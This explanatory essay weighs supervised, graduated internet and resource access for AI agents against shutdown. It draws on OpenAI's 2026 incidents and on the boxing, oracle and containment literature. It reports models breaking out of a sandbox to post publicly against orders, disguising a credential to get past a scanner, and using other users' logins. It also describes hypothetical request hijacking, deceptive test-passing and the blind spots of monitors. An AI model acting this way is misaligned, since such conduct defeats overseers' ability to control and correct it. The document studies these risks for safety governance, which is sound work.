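# Supervised Internet and Resource Access for Advanced AI as an Alternative to Shutdown

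## The options between full access and shutdown

Supervised access lets a developer keep running an advanced AI system it does not fully trust, while people decide how much of the internet, computing power, money and other resources the system can use. It is relevant mainly to agents, AI systems that use tools such as a browser or a code interpreter to pursue a task over many steps. An agent with an internet connection can change things on other people's computers, and some agents now work for days at a time.

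There are three main positions on what to do when an advanced AI system behaves dangerously, or might. The first is to shut it down or cut it off completely from outside networks. The second is graduated access, in which a committee grants access in steps and states in advance what would widen, narrow or end each grant. The third is to put trustees or a guardian in charge and let the system, or a person acting for it, ask for more access. Their supporters disagree about a good deal, but they are choosing among the same measures.

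OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had to choose among these options in 2026. An internal model built to work alone for very long periods had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Staff also tried the model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model found a method that improved markedly on earlier results. It had been told to report only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it instead followed the contest's rules, under which entrants post their results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed software environment meant to keep it off outside networks, and then posted its results. Earlier models had given up when they met the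 same barrier.

This is usually called misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a system's developers or users intended. The harm was slight and the research was good, so the right response is less obvious than it would be after a theft. After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests and monitoring based on what had gone wrong, and then restored access for a limited group of staff.

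### From monitoring to deletion

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) write in *Deployment corrections* that when a model already in use turns out to be dangerous, its developer can restrict who uses it, how often, with which capabilities and for what purposes, or can shut it down. They had paying customers in mind, so many of their measures apply to users. The table below applies their approach to an agent and lists the measures from mildest to most severe.

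| Measure | What it stops | What work remains possible | How easily keepers can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Nothing by itself, though keepers can halt a bad run sooner | All of it | At once |
| Approval of each action | Any single action that the reviewer recognises as harmful | All of it, at the reviewer's pace | At once |
| List of permitted sites | Contact with every site off the list | Whatever the listed sites can support | At once, site by site |
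| Stored copy of the web | Contact with live sites, including posting and messaging | Searching and reading saved pages, practising with saved applications | Quickly, by reconnecting |
| Isolation | All traffic with outside networks | Mathematics, coding and analysis on material already inside | Quickly, by reconnecting |
| Pause | One run, one use or one training process, for a time | None in the paused work | By resuming, usually after repairs and tests |
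| Shutdown | The system's operation, with no set plan to resume | None by the system, though staff can study the stored model | Possible for as long as a copy survives |
| Deletion | All future use of the deleted copies | None | Impossible, unless another copy exists |

The last column covers only whether the measure itself can be undone, not what the agent does under it. Keepers can lift or tighten a list of permitted sites in a minute, but they cannot retrieve what the agent sent while the list was too permissive. Mild measures are easy to undo but leave the agent room to take irreversible actions. Deletion is hard to undo but prevents any further actions of that kind.

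Monitoring is a large undertaking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a system that begins with detectors inspecting a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step. Anything suspicious goes to slower and more expensive automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of its work. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. According to OpenAI, the system uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models.

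Requiring approval for each action is stricter for a short task, but over a longer one it can miss harm that comes from a series of steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI described a second incident with its long-running model, which tried to recover other systems' private answers to a problem. An automated scanner blocked the attempt because it contained a credential (a password or key that opens a system). The model disguised the credential and tried again, openly explaining in its comments to the user that it was getting around the scanner. For this reason, the company's repaired system monitors the whole session. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who may let it continue if the alarm was false.

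A list of permitted sites has to distinguish reading from writing to be useful in a case like this one. An agent would go to GitHub to read the speedrun's rules and past entries, but GitHub is also where the agent posted against orders. A list that names only the site would permit both the reading and the posting.

A stored copy of the web avoids that difficulty because it doesn't connect the model to anyone. Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI has moved to this arrangement for training its most advanced models. According to the company's statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), models in this "offline world" can still learn to browse, search and use applications. They keep their browsers and coding tools, but may communicate only with approved agents. They lose anything that depends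 on a response from the real world, such as current prices, correspondence or a page posted yesterday.

Isolation means running a system with no route to outside networks. Writers on AI safety proposed it, often as "boxing", long before capable agents existed. It overlaps with the stored web, since the stored copy normally sits inside an isolated environment. Complete isolation is rarer than the word implies. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI still kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication after an earlier tightening of access. Engineers have practical reasons to keep such connections, but each is a possible route out of the isolated environment.

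### What it means to stop a model

An AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a run is one instance of computers loading and using that file. Thousands of runs can use the same weights at once, so stopping one doesn't stop the others. Even if the operators stop every run, the file remains and can be loaded again. Putting down an animal, by contrast, is permanent. A power plant can restart after an emergency stop, but it is a single facility whose operators can see whether it is running.

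OpenAI made three separate decisions of this kind in September 2026, after an agent in training got past its network restrictions. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the company's report. OpenAI stopped the agent's training run, paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October, and announced that it would never resume training the model involved. None of these decisions required deleting any files.

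The tools for stopping a single run are now quite precise. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a service that OpenAI introduced in November 2026 for its research computers. Every research job receives an identification number. Each time the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether that number still has permission. To stop the job, Control Room records the number as terminated, and further requests fail. This takes at most 35 seconds from the instruction. If Control Room fails, every job loses permission and stops. Control Room terminates only the job, so the same model can continue serving other jobs.

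An order to "shut down" a model is therefore ambiguous. O'Brien and colleagues distinguished four actions it could mean: withdrawing the model from the market, cutting power to the machines that host it, decommissioning it by destroying the data or equipment, and forbidding its return until an independent review approves. After a market withdrawal, the developer can still use the model internally, which is the kind of use in which the GitHub incident happened. The ban pending review is a rule about restarting the model, and it assumes there is a body to hear the case for doing so.

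All four depend on the developer holding every copy of the model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues left openly released models out of their scheme because most of the restrictions are unenforceable once outsiders have the weights. Theft of the weights would have the same effect.

Stopping a run also does not undo its results. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but six later record entries in the speedrun cite it. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which came across the post while another company was testing the model and used the discovery in its own entry. This did no damage, but if the post had contained a stolen password or working attack code, even a perfect off switch would have made no difference by then.

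### Access to things other than the internet

Access, in the broad sense, covers whatever a system can reach or use: networks (including the internet, which gets most of the attention), credentials, computing power, money, memory and other agents.

An agent can misbehave without going online. When OpenAI replayed some of its earlier incidents with the new monitoring in place, the monitoring missed a few actions that the company judged low-severity. In one of them, the model found that a resource had disappeared, logged in to other machines under its user's name without good reason, and tried and failed to enter machines belonging to other employees. Giving the model fewer credentials would have prevented this, but cutting off its internet access would not have.

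Other resources can also be limited. O'Brien and colleagues listed caps on how many requests a model can make in a given time, shorter context windows (the amount of text a model can consider at once) and sessions that reset after a set number of exchanges. The last two restrict the model's memory and therefore its ability to continue a plan. Money needs a ceiling because it buys most of the other resources. An agent with a payment card can rent computers or hire a person to do what its restrictions forbid.

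Developers tend to grant several kinds of access together. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, with a safety review before each advance. In the research stage, models train without the live internet (the real public network, as opposed to a stored copy). According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the same policy, once a model reaches internal use, employees can give it access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and the company's own infrastructure. An agent that needs to read the news has no obvious need to change the company's code, and a supervisor who makes one decision for all four kinds of access will either refuse too much or grant too much.

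### The possible supervisors

There are four main candidates for making these decisions. The developer's own staff make most of them today, and at OpenAI they include a Safety Advisory Group that may review whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. A board committee would answer for the organisation as a whole, as the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board does when it oversees the staff's judgments. Trustees would control access under a trust, a legal arrangement for the good of a beneficiary or a stated purpose. A public authority would act for everyone outside the company. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to set security requirements and strengthen the public bodies that evaluate models before release, but this falls well short of having them decide what an individual agent may access.

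The system, or someone acting on its behalf, could petition any of the four for more access or against a restriction or shutdown. Whether the supervisor has to listen depends on the petitioner's standing, meaning the legal capacity to bring a question before a court or another deciding body.

### Five tests of reasonable supervision

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, divide supervision into control and oversight. Control is operational and prevents failures by acting before or during a system's work. Oversight either works through policy and governance or comes after the event, and it finds faults and arranges for their repair. Their central point is that oversight meant to prevent harm still depends on control. For example, a committee's decision to keep an agent off the internet needs a working barrier to enforce it.

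Supervision of an agent's access is reasonable, in the sense that matters here, if it passes five tests.

1. The restriction holds. An agent that is looking for a way out does not find one, or finds one so rarely that the remaining safeguards can cope. In the speedrun case the sandbox failed after an hour.

2. Someone stops a breach in time. Manheim and Homewood observe that live human oversight works only if the supervisor can step in before the damage occurs, and some systems are too fast for that. The 35 seconds of Control Room begin when somebody decides to stop the job. Before that, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring bringing up a concern, and staff then have another 30 to rule out a false alarm. On those targets a serious breach could run for about an hour, which is as long as the model needed to get out of its sandbox in the first place.

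3. The supervisors understand what they approve. They need to know what goes into the system and what comes out, how its parts interact and how it responds to change. This is a demanding standard. Manheim and Homewood point out that even the programmers who maintain a complex piece of software often do not understand the effects of a change to its code, so a reviewer who watches an AI system make such changes in real time is not exercising meaningful oversight.

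4. They can say no. Some organisations put a person in an automated process to tick a box, and the process takes no account of that person's judgment. Commercial pressure can have the same effect, since a shutdown may break customers' products and send them to a competitor, as O'Brien and colleagues warned. When OpenAI restored access to its long-running model, it reported that it had "concluded" that this was possible. It did not name the people who decided, or mention whether anyone outside the project could have refused.

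5. The benefit justifies the remaining risk. For the risk, the most developed tool is the safety case, a structured argument from evidence that an activity is safe enough to go ahead, which industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier training run, and concedes that full safety cases remain an aspiration. The benefit needs the same care. What counts is the extra value of the wider access, over and above what the agent could do under the next stricter measure. The speedrun model made its discovery inside the sandbox, and Slack was all it needed to report it. Going out to GitHub added nothing to the research that OpenAI had asked for.

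## The case for shutdown or complete isolation

The speedrun model got out of its sandbox in an hour and used the connection only to enter a contest. The case for shutdown or complete isolation begins with the concern that a more capable system with a worse aim would presumably get out too. Its main proponents had set out most of the case by 2014, when they were writing about superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than the most gifted people. Much of the disagreement among the three positions is about how far that reasoning applies to the agents of 2026.

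### Early proposals for confinement

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task could also design better machines. It would be the last invention anyone needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Eric Drexler later proposed that builders confine such a machine, physically or by rules, rather than rely on its docility, so that people could examine its results and use them safely.

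Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years of the prisoner's time, he thought, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. OpenAI has set itself a limit of half an hour to rule out a false alarm, which at that ratio would give the prisoner 57 years. Vinge chose the million for illustration, but his argument also holds at much smaller ratios, as long as the system can make many attempts while its keepers make one decision.

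However, Vinge thought that laws against building such machines would only ensure that someone else built them first, because the economic and military advantages of automation are too large to refuse. He also worried that rules built into a machine, if strict enough to be safe, would make it clearly less able than unrestricted machines, which competition would then favour.

In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, was more hopeful. He took up the philosopher David Chalmers's problem of how to keep such a system from leaking, and proposed a protocol for a more secure confinement environment. He claimed only that it "might delay" the harm while people benefited from the machine. Yampolskiy (2022) was less hopeful, arguing that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled. Delay is worth having if somebody uses the time to repair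 the system or build better defences, but otherwise it only postpones the escape.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom described four ways of limiting what a machine can do, which he called capability control. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) summarises all four. Boxing, or confinement, isolates the machine from networks and physical contact. Incentives make it depend on a reward that people control. Stunting limits it to slower hardware or poorer data. Tripwires shut it down automatically if it becomes too dangerous.

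Bostrom did not trust any method of capability control on its own. A machine controlled through rewards may calculate that people will fail to deliver them. A machine sealed in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, is safer, but people give up most of what they built it for. He also argued that even a minimal communication channel removes the guarantee of safety. He therefore recommended capability control only as a supplement to giving the machine acceptable goals.

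### The question-only design

The best-known compromise between isolating an AI and using it is a system that may only answer questions. *Oracle AI*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, credits Bostrom with the name "oracle". *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. It works in isolation, with no browser, no credentials and no way to write to anyone but the questioner. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Human Compatible* (2019) that if superintelligence were known to be only a decade away, developers should build an oracle with no internet access and constrained answers rather than a general-purpose agent.

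Keepers can narrow the channel further by accepting only yes-or-no questions. The oracle can then give its best guess in a single bit, which leaves very little room for a hidden message. An oracle that accepts open questions needs some standard for choosing among the many true answers, and it loses most of this protection. Bostrom suggested building several oracles with slightly different code and information, and showing people an answer only when all of them agree. This would catch a lie told by only one oracle, but not an error or aim that they all share. The 2012 paper also covers physical security, which questions are safe to ask, and "utility indifference", a way of designing a system's goals so that it gains nothing by influencing a chosen event, such as its own shutdown.

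Even so, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom found "considerable challenges" in the design, because people ask an oracle questions to act on the answers. Suppose staff ask for a repair to a network filter, and the answer is two hundred lines of code. Only text has left the box, but once the staff install it, the code runs outside with whatever permissions the filter has. Safety then depends on whether a reviewer understood every line. Answers about medicine or investments also reach the world through the people who follow them.

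*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a follow-up paper by Armstrong, lists three ways an oracle AI, which only answers questions, can go wrong: traps, social engineering (manipulating people into doing what the software cannot) and people becoming dependent on the oracle. The first two require the system to have a bad aim, but dependence does not. A system built to answer questions well could plausibly aim to get more computing power, which would help it answer better, or to choose the questions itself, which would help even more.

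Armstrong nevertheless judged oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs. If an isolated AI can influence the outside world through a line of text that people read, it could do so far more, and much faster, through an internet connection. A committee choosing between an oracle and an AI with internet access should take Armstrong's ranking seriously, but it considers only risk, and by that measure a machine that is switched off is safer than an oracle. Anyone who prefers isolation to shutdown is therefore already weighing benefits against risks, as a committee would.

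Keepers may also want to isolate a system only temporarily, while they find out what they have built. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) expect careful research teams to test their systems thoroughly before using them, but warn that testing a system with human-level intelligence or above may itself be unsafe. Like the oracle's questioners, the testers have to read the output and decide what to do next.

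### From capability to shutdown

The argument against supervised access, as opposed to the argument for an oracle, runs in four steps.

The case for shutdown or complete isolation starts from the claim that a capable system finds weaknesses its operators missed. The operators have to close every route out because the system needs only one. The speedrun model found one, and more serious cases followed in 2026. Operators strengthen a barrier when they repair the weaknesses a system finds. But the next system to test it is usually more capable, so the repairs have to improve faster than the systems do, and no general argument can show whether they will.

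A committee also decides more slowly than the system acts, since an agent can take thousands of actions between two meetings. The committee's defenders can answer that it sets the conditions in advance and software enforces them at machine speed, as Control Room does when it ends a job. This addresses the speed problem well, but it leaves urgent decisions to a monitor, which is also software, and a capable system may find weaknesses in it.

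The case for shutdown also rests on harms that nobody can undo. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorts fifteen developments that would make AI harder to restrain by how easily governments could reverse them. It rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model and the release of an autonomous model, which could acquire computing power and copy itself to new machines without human help. By comparison, a mistaken shutdown would lose some weeks of work.

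Repetition makes this asymmetry worse. If the chance of an irreversible escape in any one month is p, the chance of at least one in n months is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At one per cent a month, the chance over five years is about 45 per cent. The formula assumes that p is constant and that the months are independent. In practice p may fall as keepers learn, or rise as they grant more access. Nobody has measured p for any real agent. It may be practically zero for a weak one, since an agent that can't keep itself running outside its developer's computers can't escape for good, even if it can leak a password.

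A system may also resist being shut down, a possibility researchers have begun to test, but where it is running probably matters more. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider it relatively straightforward to shut down a system confined to data centres. They don't know whether anyone could shut down a system that had spread widely across personal computers. The last resorts they list for further research include switching off parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic-pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Shutdown is therefore most reliable before a system has had the access it would need to spread, which is a strong reason to limit that access.

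The last step in the argument is that pressure to restore access grows as the system becomes more useful. Barnett expects the economy, the military and daily life to become dependent on AI, making the downsides of restraint increasingly visible even if the risks of continuing are greater. The same can happen inside a company, where every team that builds its work around an agent's access stands to lose something if that access is withdrawn. If so, refusing access at the start is easier than withdrawing it later.

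Of the four steps, this one gives the weakest support for shutdown, because the same commercial pressure would work against a shutdown order. A board that cannot refuse wider access to a profitable system is unlikely to keep that system switched off. Commercial pressure is a reason not to leave the decision to people who stand to profit from it, and supporters of a committee can agree with that.

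Together, the four steps make a strong case against giving internet access to a system that can both escape without help and keep itself running afterwards. The case against giving access to a less capable agent depends on how much damage it could do before somebody stopped it, and on how much its work is worth.

### What computability theory rules out

Alfonseca and colleagues offer a seemingly more conclusive argument, a mathematical proof that nobody can contain a superintelligence. Their paper circulated in 2016 and appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021.

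The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no general procedure can solve it for every program and input, so computer scientists call it undecidable.

Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligent machine as a program R that receives the state of the world, D, as its input and acts on the world according to the result, R(D). The machine is "containable" if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict that R(D) will harm people, and allows it to act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a test, which they call Harm(R, D). The test must always finish, and it must always be right about whether running R on D would harm people. The proof shows that there is no such test:

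1. Suppose that Harm exists and works for every program and every input.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, if T ever stops, carries out an instruction that harms people.
3. Running T on I harms nobody, because T has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T stops, and only if T stops.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm, with T and I as the input. If the answer is yes, T stops. If the answer is no, T runs for ever.
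5. Harm would then solve the halting problem for every program and every input. Since nothing can do that, Harm cannot exist.

To apply its argument about programs in general to superintelligence, the paper assumes that a superintelligent machine could run any program and that at least one harmful action is open to it. It also cites Rice's theorem, a broader result that no general procedure can determine whether a program has a given behavioural property if some programs have that property and others lack it. Intelligence is such a property, so by this reasoning people might not know when a superintelligent machine had arrived.

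The proof is sound, but it establishes less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that no single test can be right about every program. A test could still be right about one particular program, and a cautious test could block every program it cannot clear, including some harmless ones. Engineers already prove that certain restricted kinds of software, such as train scheduling systems, behave correctly. Alfonseca and colleagues answer that these methods limit programs and inputs in ways that would be unworkable for a machine built to deal with epidemics or climate change.

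They also point out that prediction quickly becomes impractical. In 2010 a researcher found a theoretical computer with only six internal states that does eventually stop, but the number of steps it takes has more than 36,000 digits. A keeper can get around this difficulty by setting a deadline of, say, a million steps, running the program for that long, and treating it as unsafe if it hasn't finished.

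The proof does not apply to complete disconnection. The paper's definition says a control strategy must allow harmless actions, which complete disconnection does not try to do. The third step of the proof also assumes that a program with no outside contact does no harm, as supporters of isolation believe. Whether a particular disconnection holds depends on practical matters, such as the connections engineers leave open for logging, and on what people do with the machine's output.

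A committee cannot obtain a program that will certify every agent as harmless, and the same is true for the software on a phone. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without proof of safety and are reasonably confident in them for practical purposes. They doubt that this confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but they accept that computability theory cannot settle the question.

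### Stopping one system or halting the field

Someone who wants a developer to switch off one dangerous model may still accept the developer training another. OpenAI made this kind of limited decision in September 2026, when it chose to abandon one model permanently but only pause its other work. Halting frontier development, the training of systems more capable than the best existing ones, is a much larger demand. Its supporters argue that switching off one system achieves little if a competitor, or the same company, soon trains another like it.

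Barnett and colleagues set out what a coordinated halt would take. Governments would act mainly through AI chips, because advanced training needs many of them and only a few factories can make them. Authorities would track shipments, gather the chips in registered data centres and monitor their use. The paper compares five plans built from such measures. One would stop the production of new AI chips worldwide. Another, *A Narrow Path*, would use licences and a treaty to prevent superintelligence for two decades, while *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on states threatening to sabotage one another's most destabilising projects. Most of the five plans depend on technology that the paper rates as not ready, such as secure methods for verifying a chip's location.

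In a 2026 paper, Barnett explains why he would intervene at training rather than later. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised processors (GPUs), but a cluster of a few can run the finished model. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk, and training leaves copies on many chips. A government that deleted a dangerous model in good faith could not prove to a rival that every copy was gone.

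Training an AI to a given level of ability also takes less computing power each year. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 annually. At the low end, a training run that needs 10,000 chips now would need about 40 in five years. At the high end, it would need about three in two years, and inspectors would have little hope of finding it.

Barnett admits that nobody knows where the point of no return is, and concludes that governments should act before the signs are clear. On its own, this reasoning could justify early action against almost any technology. But his proposals are milder than a halt. He wants governments to track chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop monitoring and talk to rival states, so that they could impose a halt later if they judged it necessary. There is a much stronger case for keeping that option open than for halting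 now.

His plan would also let people keep using existing models, which he does not regard as catastrophically dangerous. People would therefore give up less under a halt, and the halt would be easier to defend. But a halt on training would not settle how much access an existing agent should have. A government could stop training new models while a committee widened the access of an old one.

Barnett and colleagues concede that restrictions would slow some benefits of technology, but they expect many of the advantages of narrow AI (systems built for a limited kind of task) to remain. That offers less reassurance about the benefits of long-running agents, which are valuable largely because they can do many kinds of work without constant supervision.

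A harder objection is that shutdown does not stop copies or rival systems that others control. A careful developer that stops alone may give the lead to a less careful one, as Vinge predicted. Barnett accepts that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind, and concludes that lasting restraint requires international inspection. He points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. AI weights are much easier to hide than missiles, so his plan depends on counting chips.

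The objection is weaker when a developer is deciding about a single agent whose weights it has never released. Unless somebody has stolen the weights, switching the agent off ends the danger from that agent, whatever competitors do. The developer loses the agent's work and may fall behind its rivals, but the protection does not depend on a sandbox or a reviewer.

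## The case for graduated access under a committee

Supporters of graduated access think a developer can often keep much of an agent's work without accepting all the danger. A committee would widen the agent's access only as evidence accumulated.

The scheme comes mainly from three papers, each written for a different setting. O'Brien and colleagues (2023) set out a range of restrictions for models sold to customers. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, proposed limits for models that a company uses only internally. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposed board and pause rules for a hypothetical US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas.

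### Why testing is not enough

O'Brien and colleagues give several reasons why tests before release miss dangers. The tests are immature, and a general-purpose model has too many uses to test them all. Some faults appear only when a model meets other software, other models or hostile users, and some harms take months to develop. A deceptive model might detect that it is being tested and "play along" until the test is over. Even a good test goes out of date, because developers keep updating the model after its release and users find ways to get more out of it, for instance by connecting it to new tools.

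Someone who wants the system switched off could accept all of this and cite it in support of shutdown. The case for graduated access also depends on the claim that limited use reveals faults while they are still small. An agent that tends to disregard instructions will probably do so on a minor matter before it has the chance to do so on a major one, and staff are likely to notice if it has few users and is closely monitored. This is plausible for faults that come from carelessness or poor training, but much less so for a system that behaves well until it has enough access to do serious damage.

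Supporters also argue that keepers can restrict only the dangerous function. The 2023 menu includes limits on tools, which can stop a model from browsing or calling other software, and limits on autonomy, which can stop it from setting itself new goals or carrying out tasks at all. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company raises the number of prompts its customers may send each hour. Customers start building agents on the model, and someone uses such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the hourly limit for everyone except certain safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, which a shutdown would have cut off too. It lifts the limit some months later, after identifying the culprits.

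However, keepers need a diagnosis to target a restriction. Journalists had already found out what the agents were doing in that case. When nobody knows which function is causing the trouble, keepers have to restrict much more.

### How an agent would earn wider access

Stix and colleagues would divide the first decision between two bodies. An Internal Deployment Team, drawn from the company's staff, would test a new model before anyone uses it and report the results. An Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, preferably made up of outsiders, would then decide whether the company may use the model. If the board approves, it would write a policy stating who may use the model and for what. For example, the policy might give security researchers full access and the sales department none. It would also cover other AI systems that use the model, since an AI system can have its own account and permissions.

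The proposed technical limits include caps on the number of requests, separate networks, a ceiling on the share of critical code that the model may write, and permissions that expire. Expiry is a small feature, but it has a large effect because a busy or timid committee could otherwise leave the access in place by doing nothing. If a permission lapses after a month, someone has to argue for renewing it.

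They also recommend that permissions become narrower as systems become more capable. A model can still earn wider access under this rule if its record counts only for that model. Its own good conduct would expand its permissions, but a more capable successor would start again near the lowest level of access.

For later steps, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes checkpoints before training, after the first main stage of training, before internal use, and at every "permission expansion point", where a model would gain access to more systems, data or computing power. One of her examples is connecting a trained model to the internet. At each checkpoint, the technical team has to present a safety case, and the board has to approve it by a supermajority. The board would also set how much risk it will accept. For comparison, US nuclear regulators expect a reactor's designers to show that a large core meltdown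 would happen less than once in 10,000 years.

Nobody can produce a figure like that for an AI agent. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that developers cannot yet build full safety cases for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. Stix and colleagues instead rely on tripwires, which oblige a company to act only once a model meets set conditions. The difference matters most when a test is inconclusive, because a tripwire rule then leaves the agent's access alone, while a safety-case rule blocks the next step. Tripwires suit access that keepers can easily take back. For a first connection to the live internet, the safety-case rule is better, because the agent's mistakes there may be permanent and the tests are poor.

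The table below illustrates the scheme with an imaginary research agent. A real committee would choose the steps to fit the work.

| Access | Evidence needed first | What would narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated computer with supplied files | Tests of the model's abilities and of the barrier | Any attempt to get past the barrier |
| Stored copy of the web | A clean record in isolation, including on impossible tasks where the right response is to stop | Searching the saved pages for ways round its restrictions |
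| Reading from listed live sites | Outside testers try to send data out through the connection, and fail | Any unexplained outgoing data |
| Posting to listed sites, with approval for each post | Reviewers catch harmful posts that testers have planted | A post that differs from the approved version |
| Wider internet, with limits on money and credentials | A safety case that a supermajority accepts | A jump in the model's abilities, or a gap in the logs |

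The last row is a bigger step than the others. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes agents that a single organisation governs from agents that meet strangers' agents on the open internet. An organisation can inspect and halt everything inside its own system, but on the open internet, failures can arise between agents with different owners, and no single organisation can control all of them. A committee that permits this step gives up some of its power to correct a mistake, so it shouldn't grant permission automatically after good conduct on the earlier steps.

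### Who may stop an agent, and who may restart it

Keepers have to choose the triggers for narrowing access before they need them. O'Brien and colleagues recommend automatic triggers where harm would come too fast for people to intervene, and manual ones for problems that nobody foresaw. The threshold should be low for mild responses and high for severe ones, since operators learn to ignore alarms that are often false. In the government project, staff would have to report a worrying ability well before it reached the level that requires a pause, so that the board has some warning.

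One of the invented cases from 2023 shows these parts working together. A model with internet access has been on sale for a week when a customer asks it for a universal antiviral drug. The model decides it needs more computing power and breaks into the channel that carries other customers' requests. It replaces some of their questions with pieces of its own problem and reads the answers. Between one and two in the morning, about 15% of responses are unrelated to what the customer asked, and over the next hour the figure rises to 30%. An automatic limit then closes the service to everyone except a few essential users.

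In this story, the restriction takes effect when 3% of responses are marked unsatisfactory. But customers see only about a tenth of the bad responses, because software handles the rest. By the story's figures, then, about 30% of responses must be bad before the restriction takes effect. A trigger depends on what the monitors can observe, which may lag well behind what the agent is doing. The restriction also doesn't solve the problem, because the essential users still get strange answers. By five o'clock the security team has worked out that somebody is tampering with the requests. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader shuts the model down without further permission, as the company's plan allows.

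Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff, however junior, stop a training run. The employee would go to a single point of contact, whose only job is to carry out the order to stop. Senior staff would take turns in this post, and while on duty they would not interact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee would then have to justify the halt, perhaps within an hour, and a longer halt would need approval from more senior people. Toyota similarly lets its assembly workers stop the production line by pulling a cord.

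This makes it easy to halt a run by mistake or out of malice. She suggests an alternative in which junior staff could only request a pause, and a compliance team would quickly review the request. She prefers the immediate halt because nobody knows how much warning there would be before a serious loss of control. The choice is even easier for a single agent's internet access, since a false alarm usually wastes a few hours of work.

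In the government project, a single worried employee can pause a training run, but the board has the final say on whether it may continue. The technical team has to present a new safety case, and resumption would be among the decisions that need a supermajority of the board. Restarting is deliberately harder than stopping, which is reasonable as long as staff can clear up obvious false alarms without waiting for a board meeting.

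Drug trials work roughly like this. O'Brien and colleagues point to the Covid-19 trials that AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly paused when a participant fell ill, before anyone knew whether the treatment was responsible. The investigator reports the illness to the company, which informs the regulator and an independent safety board. The board investigates and may recommend a restart, a longer pause, or a slow restart with more tests, and regulators review its advice. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials. The process was slow, but it kept the decision about whether it was safe to continue out of the hands of people eager for results.

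Contracts can undermine all of this when a model is on sale. If a developer has promised customers that the service will almost always be available, every day of a pause costs the developer money. The paper advises developers to write an exception for dangerous models into their contracts.

### OpenAI's pause and restoration in July 2026

OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on 20 July 2026, after going through the whole cycle. None of its existing tests had shown that the model might break out of its sandbox or disguise a credential to get past a scanner. OpenAI learned of both behaviours during limited, monitored use by its own staff, and paused that use.

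Its engineers then turned the incidents into tests, and found that models that did better on them also behaved more safely in real use. They also found that their models got worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, and trained the model to remember them. They added the monitor that follows a whole session, and gave users a better view of what the model had done.

The memory training fixes cases where a model goes wrong because it has lost track of something its user said hours earlier. But forgetfulness doesn't explain the disguised credential, because the model described the disguise in its comments as a way around the scanner. OpenAI had to rely on the monitor and the rest of the model's training to deal with that sort of conduct.

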